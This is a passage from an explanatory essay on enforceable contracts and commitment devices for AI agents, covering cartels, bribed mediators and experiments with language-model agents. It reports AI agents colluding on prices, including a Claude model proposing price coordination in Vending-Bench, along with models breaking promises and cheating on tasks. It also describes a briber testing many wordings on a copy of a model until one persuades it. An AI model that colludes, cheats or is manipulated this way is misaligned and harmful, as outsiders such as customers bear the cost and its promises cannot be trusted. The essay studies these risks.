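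The proof is constructive. Each player names a lottery, a fallback action, and a random number between 0 and 1. If they name different lotteries, each plays the fallback action, chosen to hold down the other's payoff. If they name the same lottery, their devices add the two random numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. Neither player can bias the draw, because the fractional part is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is uniformly random and independent of the other. On a public blockchain, both players would first have to submit their numbers in sealed form.

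In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee themselves a payoff of 1, so the theorem covers the fair outcome of 3 each and even the outcome of 1 each. It also covers the extortionate outcome of 4.2 for the leader and 1.2 for the follower, which comes from a lottery with a 40% chance that both cooperate and a 60% chance that only the follower does. The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium with an efficient outcome exists in a single encounter, which people sometimes treat as good news. But there are many other equilibria, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach an efficient one.

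Its minimum guarantee can also be quite weak, because it depends on how much harm the other players can do. The strongest bidder at the auction normally gained 7, but her rivals' threats could reduce that to 4. A player's guaranteed minimum may be much worse than what she would get if nobody committed.

Kalai and colleagues recognise that players would probably have to talk beforehand to settle on the same contract. They say the method extends to more than two players if those punishing a deviation can coordinate. Later work deals with private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) proves a similar result, with the added condition that players must have no reason to misrepresent what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that players can reach further outcomes if they can commit to disclosing their information only under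 certain conditions.

### When promises to pay go wrong

Players might not have such a convenient set of devices and may only be able to promise each other money, as an outside briber does in k-implementation. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, study games in which the players first make binding offers of payments that depend on what everyone does. They find that this doesn't always lead to an efficient outcome, even if everyone knows everything relevant and contracts cost nothing.

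The prisoner's dilemma illustrates what can go wrong. Suppose Ann and Bob each promise to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating. Each is now better off cooperating whatever the other does, so both cooperate, the payments cancel out, and both get 3. But Ann can do better if she still promises Bob 2.1 when both cooperate, but only 1.1 when he cooperates and she defects.

Bob still does better by cooperating. If Ann cooperates, he gets 3 instead of 2.9, and if she defects, he gets 1.1 instead of 1. Since Ann can count on his cooperation, she defects, receives 5, pays him 1.1 and keeps 3.9. Their combined payoff has fallen from 6 to 5, but she is better off than before. Two generous promises are therefore unstable, because each player wants to use the payments to influence the other's choice and not just to reward it.

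The rules for making offers matter too. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players can sustain more of a certain type of efficiency by taking turns to make offers than by making them simultaneously. These results show that making every promise enforceable is not enough to produce good outcomes for the people who make them. They don't contradict Kalai and colleagues, whose devices let each player respond to the other's entire commitment.

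### Whether enforcement is neutral

It is tempting to conclude that contracts help harmful and beneficial deals equally. The argument runs as follows:

1. A contract enforces a deal by changing what the parties gain or lose by breaking it.
2. Parties who care only about their own payoffs will keep the deal if breaking it would leave them worse off.
3. A harmful deal and a beneficial one can offer the parties the same payoffs, as the cartel and the drainage channel do.
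4. A bond that sustains one will therefore sustain the other.

The second premise is the most doubtful, since some people refuse to harm others even when it pays, which makes harmful deals somewhat harder to arrange. If the premise holds, the reasoning is sound for any matched pair of deals. But a conclusion about smart contracts in general also requires that harmful and beneficial deals have equally good alternatives to smart contracts, and they usually don't. The farmers could sign an ordinary contract and go to court, while the sellers in the cartel could not. A new way to enforce deals regardless of the law therefore helps the cartel more than the farmers.

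The farmers can publish their contract, but a cartel has to hide its contract from regulators, which makes it harder to use. An extortionist's threat works only if the victim knows about it and believes it. Kalai and colleagues mention a related debate about players who send an agent with secret instructions. Some economists argued that such instructions could not change the outcome, while others showed that they sometimes could. A Dark DAO offers a way around the problem of secrecy, and one that served a cartel of two would be easier to hide than one that had to recruit thousands of voters.

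Outsiders could also pay the parties to break a harmful deal. The cartel with bonds of 6 is very vulnerable to this. A seller who keeps to the deal is only 1 better off than one who cheats, so customers could offer him 2 to charge the lower price, which would be worth 17.5 to them. The sellers would need bonds of more than 22.5 each to withstand any offer the customers would be willing to make. That may not be difficult, since they get the money back if neither cheats.

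Paying people to abandon harmful deals also gives others a reason to make them. If customers were known to pay 2 for each broken cartel, two sellers could form a cartel in the hope of being paid to break it. Jackson and Wilkie's results give little reason to assume that bargaining over such payments would lead to a good outcome, even among people who could bargain freely.

The customers would also have to organise. If there are 1,000 of them, each loses only 0.0175 to the cartel, so it would take at least 115 to raise the payment of 2 without anyone paying more than they would gain. A contract could collect their contributions and refund everyone if the total fell short, but each customer would still prefer to let others pay. The customers would also first have to discover that the cartel existed, while the two sellers only have to find each other.

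## AI agents that can sign enforceable contracts

The two sellers in the cartel could both be AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for someone, such as comparing products and buying one. An agent can write a smart contract and put it on a blockchain, where another agent can check it before agreeing to a deal. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that smart contracts need no special changes for this, because two people would make the same agreement in the same way.

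### Why researchers want agents to be able to commit

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players already know everything relevant, so talking longer or understanding each other better wouldn't help them. Dafoe and colleagues use this to argue that cooperative agents need a way to commit.

People mostly rely on courts and reputations to enforce agreements, but neither suits AI agents very well. A user can start and delete agents at will, so an agent may not last long enough to build a reputation. Chan and colleagues add that it is unclear how reliably an agent would respond to a legal threat or a social norm. They expect software such as smart contracts to be more useful in the short term, though not for deals that depend on facts a blockchain can't check, such as the condition of a building.

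They suggest that agents could fund shared projects through contracts that take each contribution only if enough others contribute. Future agents that run AI companies could also agree not to build systems above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards, as long as their competitors do the same.

Chan and colleagues warn that better cooperation between agents could harm others outside the group, including people who are less able to use the technology. Dafoe and colleagues give human examples, such as bidders who rig an auction and peer reviewers who ask authors for money.

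Even so, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that is plausibly smaller overall. They also expect that improvements in the ability to coerce will cancel out, much as two chess players who both train end up evenly matched. They suggest that larger cooperative groups seem to have been more effective historically than smaller parasitic or rival ones.

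These arguments are weaker for smart contracts than for cooperation in general. The cartel's members gained 10 while their customers lost 17.5, so the harm to outsiders can exceed the gain to the parties. How often this happens is an empirical question. The players' powers to commit also don't cancel out if whoever commits first keeps an advantage. The large groups of the past had courts and police that could break up harmful deals, which is much harder when a program holds the money.

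Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether contracts that need every party's consent are better for cooperation than promises and threats that one party can make alone. They probably are for the parties themselves, since a party that would be harmed can decline to sign. But these contracts can still harm outsiders whose consent isn't needed, such as a cartel's customers.

An agent might also misunderstand its user and commit money to a project the user doesn't support. Chan and colleagues therefore want ways to undo an agent's actions as well as ways to make its promises binding. These aims conflict, because a deal the user can cancel isn't binding. Someone has to decide in advance which deals the user can cancel, and the other party needs to know.

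### A proposer who can take the whole gain

An early test of contracts between artificial agents used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do, and let any other agent veto it.

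In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. If the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5, a lone defector and the player who cooperated both end up with −1.5. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and both are willing to sign because −1 is better than −2.

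Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if everyone can see the state of the game and the proposer has a wide enough range of contracts to choose from, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the agents the highest possible total reward. This is a stronger guarantee than the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which also allows inefficient outcomes.

The proof also shows that the proposer can take the whole gain from a contract. In the example, the contract raises the players' total from −4 to −2. The proposer can demand a payment of 1 for signing, which leaves the other player with −2, the same as without a contract, and raises the proposer from −2 to 0. Christoffersen and colleagues accept that this is unfair in some settings and suggest limiting the payments, though this might reduce the total. Letting several agents make proposals instead may make the outcome inefficient.

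The guarantee covers only the agents in the game. If those agents are the two sellers from the cartel example, the highest total is the 30 they earn when both charge 2, so the theorem guarantees a cartel. If the customers were a third player, a price of 1 would give the highest total, because customers lose more from the cartel than the sellers gain. Whether the contract does good or harm therefore depends on who can propose and veto it.

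Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with groups of two, four and eight agents. In one, called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. The contracts gave an agent up to 0.2 reward for each piece of waste it removed. In another game, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars could give them some of its reward to let it through.

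The researchers compared contracts with three alternatives: training each agent separately, letting agents give each other gifts, and having a single controller train them all to maximise their total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts achieved the highest possible total for every group size, while separate training and gifts did far worse.

In the harder games, agents sometimes settled too early on poor contracts. Training them to respond to random contracts before letting them choose their own gave better results. With this method, agents with contracts matched or beat the single controller in the three most complex games, except when only two agents shared a large orchard and hardly needed to cooperate.

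These results concern the total reward, not how the agents shared it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites the work by Christoffersen and colleagues as a demonstration that an agent can learn to propose contracts that keep nearly all the reward for itself. Christoffersen and colleagues present this as a consequence of their proof. The contracts in their prisoner's dilemma experiment only fined defectors, so all the agents received the same reward when they all cooperated.

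### Language models that write their own contracts

More recent experiments use language models, which can negotiate in words and need no training for a particular game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. They told each model to maximise its own points and paired every model with every other.

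In the contract condition, each player wrote a contract that moved points between players depending on their choices. The players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winning contract before playing the game. In the mediator condition, players could hand their decision to a program whose rules everyone could read. In other conditions, players met the same partner repeatedly or saw a new partner's record.

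In the results below, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which successful models gradually replaced unsuccessful ones.

| Condition | Average result | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partner's record, including their past partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
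| Partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population, and the models usually justified their choices by self-interest. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" because it works even for agents that care only about their own points. That makes it robust, but it gives no reason to expect contracts that harm outsiders to work less well. They warn in their impact statement that collusion is a form of cooperation that can reduce overall welfare.

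The average also covers large differences between models. With contracts, the two versions of Gemini scored 1.06 and 1.14, more than they would have received if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o, the oldest model, scored 0.45. Claude's score has a wide margin of error, but Tewolde and colleagues say the model was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. So some models seem to have gained partly at their partners' expense.

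*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how models share the gains. Two copies of the same model cross a small board of red and blue squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of the same colour, and one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. A player can promise to spend its own chips on some of the other's later moves in return for the same favour, but can break the promise.

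Without contracts, players failed to honour 32% of these promises on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model, so contracts can make a much bigger difference with some models than with others. Broken promises were less common in other experiments. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), the worst model, also a Qwen, broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises about contributions to a shared fund.

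Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before they moved. In the most successful version, another model turned the agreement into a short piece of structured data, both players approved it, and a program made the payments automatically. This raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract. When the agreement stayed in ordinary language and the other model interpreted it at each turn, they both did so 46% of the time. Players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer further trades, often claiming that the contract already covered what they needed.

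On some boards, only the first player could reach the goal alone. With the automatic contracts to pay for moves, the weaker player's score rose by 68% on average and the stronger player's hardly changed, although theory suggests that the stronger player would take most of the gain. Nearly half of these contracts gave each player the same number of squares.

The split was less even when players negotiated over points instead of squares. On the unequal boards, 39% of the points contracts gave points to only one player. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained an average of 7.4 points from the contract. Models may exploit a strong position more easily when the contract only divides points, and many commercial deals are of this kind.

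Both experiments used simple games and models that now have successors. Wyse and colleagues also paired each model only with itself and ran most models just once on each board. A more capable model might negotiate harder or find better deals for both sides.

### Bribed mediators and false inputs

In these experiments, the researchers enforced every contract honestly. Sun and colleagues warn that agents outside the laboratory can't count on this. On a blockchain, the person who orders the transactions in the next block is in effect a mediator who can profit from what the parties tell her, because she sees their trades before they happen and can insert her own just before or after them.

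Sun and colleagues illustrate the problem with two cars at a crossing and a mediator who tells each what to do. If one car goes fast while the other stops, the fast car gets 7 and the other gets 2. The mediator tells each car to go fast a third of the time. In the remaining third, one car stops and gets 2, while the other proceeds with caution and gets 6. Each car averages about 4.3.

A driver who bribes the mediator for the fast signal gets 7 instead of 4.3, so she could pay up to about 2.7 and still benefit. The other driver's payoff falls from 4.3 to 2. (The paper assigns the gain to the wrong driver, but its payoff table supports the argument.) An honest mediator would give her that signal a third of the time, so getting it once doesn't prove bribery. An honest mediator would give it to her ten times in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts, so a corrupt mediator who wants to avoid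 detection would sell favours only occasionally.

Deposits can deter drivers from disobeying the mediator's signals. A driver told to proceed with caution would get 7 instead of 6 by going fast, so she would obey if disobeying meant forfeiting a deposit of more than 1. Deposits don't help against a bribed mediator, because both drivers are obeying the signals. The drivers could also inspect each other's programs before relying on them, but an owner could tamper with how her car reads the signal after the inspection.

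Mediators might also vouch for information that agents want to keep private. Some agents cooperate better if they know how their partners learn, but companies may not want competitors to know how their agents learn. A mediator could check the details and report only what is needed. It could also take a bribe to report something false, and no single agent would have the evidence to expose it.

A mathematical proof that an agent is running the stated model would remove the need for trust. According to Sun and colleagues, such proofs were possible in 2023 for language models the size of GPT-2, released in 2019, but made the models run 10 to 20 times more slowly.

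The cheaper alternative is to watch for broken commitments and punish them afterwards, but this fails when the gain from cheating far exceeds the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite an April 2023 incident in which this kind of failure led to a loss of $20 million.

They also expect agents to compete to be the leader, who commits first and can take most of the gain. An agent might flood the network with traffic so that other agents' commitments don't reach the mediator in time, or send the mediator messages designed to mislead it.

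The paper reports no experiment in which AI agents did any of this. It extrapolates from blockchain trading programs, which people have already designed to make large sums by exploiting the order of transactions. These programs are good evidence that some owners will build agents to do the same, but weaker evidence that an agent would do so without encouragement. Five of the six authors worked at Flashbots or the Ethereum Foundation, and they also see decentralised commitment devices as part of the solution.

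### Collusion without a contract

Agents may not need an enforceable contract to collude. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by Andon Labs, which runs the Vending-Bench test. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in the test and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked."

Collusion between sellers becomes harder as their number grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents built on a small DeepSeek model set prices in a simulated market for up to 1,000 rounds. Two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion, three took 208, and four took 542. Five sellers did not reach it in any of the ten runs.

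The earlier cartel example helps to explain this. With two sellers, each could gain 5 by undercutting the other, but would then lose 5 in every later period. With five sellers, each earns 6 in each period with the cartel and 4 without it. A seller who undercuts the others gets the whole market and earns 20, so he gains 14 now and loses only 2 in each later period.

If buyers come in every period, two sellers can sustain the cartel if they value each period at least half as much as the one before. Five sellers would have to value each period at least seven-eighths as much. With a contract, the sellers don't need to be patient, because five bonds of slightly more than 14 each would sustain the cartel even in a single period. So contracts would probably help cartels most among larger groups or strangers who meet once, and least in a market with two patient sellers.

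Agents that charge high prices may not be running a cartel in the usual sense. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how the other sellers would react if one cut its price. If they responded with cuts that made the first one unprofitable, the cartel would enforce itself. Prices alone can't show this, and some earlier evidence relied on past price patterns or on what the agents wrote. If nobody would punish a price cut, the high prices are fragile, and a contract with bonds could make them more durable.

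Ordinary commercial pressure can also make collusion more stable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly revised agents' instructions to increase the agents' profits. The agents' prices became steadier, and the behaviour carried over to unfamiliar markets. The revised instructions included advice to keep stable price differences and avoid ties. A company could adopt such instructions because they increased profits, without realising that they helped its agent collude.

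Penalties need careful design. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change a cartel's long-run price. The members pay the same fine whatever they charge, so they may as well charge the most profitable price. In the model, damages that rise with the price lead the cartel to charge less.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites two experiments on preventing collusion between agents. In one, telling agents not to collude did not reliably work, but enforcing the rule did. In the other, agents colluded less when they put down deposits that they would lose if caught. Enforceable commitments can therefore also protect outsiders, if somebody requires agents to make them.

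### What changes when a party is software

Several obstacles to harmful contracts exist because people have limited time and attention. If bribery contracts had a standard format, ordinary software could accept offers too small for a validator to consider. A language model could do this with offers in any format, including plain English.

An agent could also read a bribery contract's code in seconds, though it might miss a trap in the code. Some of the Kleros jurors may have found reading the code too much trouble.

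A briber may also be able to test his offers on a copy of an AI agent, which he couldn't do with a human voter. Sun and colleagues point out that a mediator who can simulate other agents as often as she likes has an advantage over them. If a briber can run the same model as his target, he can try out different wordings in private. Even if only one in a thousand persuades the model to accept, he can find that one and send only it.

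Restricting how a key can be used is also simpler for agents. To sell votes through the Dark DAO prototype, a person had to move her tokens to a new wallet that limited how she could use her key. An agent's owner could give it such a wallet from the start, for good reasons such as preventing it from spending more than $50 a day. But the same wallet could be used to sell the agent's votes without further preparation, and the agent would never have had an unrestricted key with which to cheat the buyer.

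This would also weaken one defence against Dark DAOs. If a DAO accepted votes only from voters who had proved that they fully controlled their keys, it would exclude every agent with a spending limit enforced in this way, including honest agents.

Remote attestation could let an agent prove what program it is running, whereas people can't check each other's intentions. Two agents in secure enclaves could each agree to cooperate only with a partner running a particular program. Such agreements are close to the commitment devices that Kalai and colleagues studied, and they could support a cartel as well as a fair trade.

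However, someone who knows which program an agent runs may still be unable to predict what it will do, because a language model's answers depend on what it reads and can change with small differences in wording. If the program in the enclave queries a model on someone else's server, the attestation doesn't cover the model's answers. Chan and colleagues note that if a commitment depends on how an agent has been modified, its user may be able to escape the commitment by switching the agent off. Money in escrow is therefore often a better guarantee than attested code, even if the enclave has no flaws.

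One person can run many agents under different names. Five apparently competing sellers might all belong to the same owner, who could raise their prices without any contract between them. False identities also make reputation less useful, because an agent that cheats can return under a new name. Escrow then becomes more attractive to honest users as well as criminals.

Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a person or company accountable for them, with the details visible only to authorised parties. The link would help investigators trace a bribe. Someone planning a crime would avoid creating one, so the proposal would work best if other agents refused to deal with agents that had no link.

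### Agents trained to refuse

Developers can train agents to turn down harmful deals even when the deals are profitable, an option that game theory usually leaves out. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested 420 teams of agents, using seven models, on a task where they could cheat. Some agents also received a message from an honest or dishonest teammate.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, whatever their teammate did. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro's behavior depended heavily on its teammate. It cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 45% with an honest one and 98% with a dishonest one.

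This experiment tested cheating on a task, but a model that won't cheat might still accept a bribe or join a cartel. An earlier Claude model proposed the price-fixing in Vending-Bench. The two results don't contradict each other, since they involve different model versions and different temptations, but they are a reason not to infer too much from one test.

Refusal also protects outsiders only if enough agents refuse. In the earlier example of a 101-person vote, a briber still won cheaply when 30 voters refused bribes of any size. An owner who wants an agent that takes bribes can choose a model that accepts them, or retrain one that its developer lets others modify.

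Competition may push owners in the same direction. In the simulated population without mechanisms, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and lost out to models that always defected. If harmful contracts are profitable, agents that refuse them could lose out in a similar way, unless the owners of agents that sign them have to pay for the harm.

An agent also has to recognise which deals to refuse. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as cooperation "in an undesired manner", without specifying who must object. If a contract lists only the parties' own payoffs, two sellers who agree on a price look much like two farmers who agree to clear a channel. An agent that wants to protect outsiders has to find out who else the deal affects, and the party proposing it has no reason to help.

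None of these experiments offered the same agents a harmful contract and a beneficial one with matching payoffs. Wyse and colleagues leave collusion to future work, and Tewolde and colleagues discuss it only as a risk. Researchers could use the cartel and the drainage channel for this comparison, with the same payoffs and the same bond of 6 in both cases, and tell the agents that the cartel's customers lose 17.5. If the agents signed both contracts equally often, their training would have done nothing to protect the customers. Another version could mention the customers without stating their loss, to see whether the agents worked it out.
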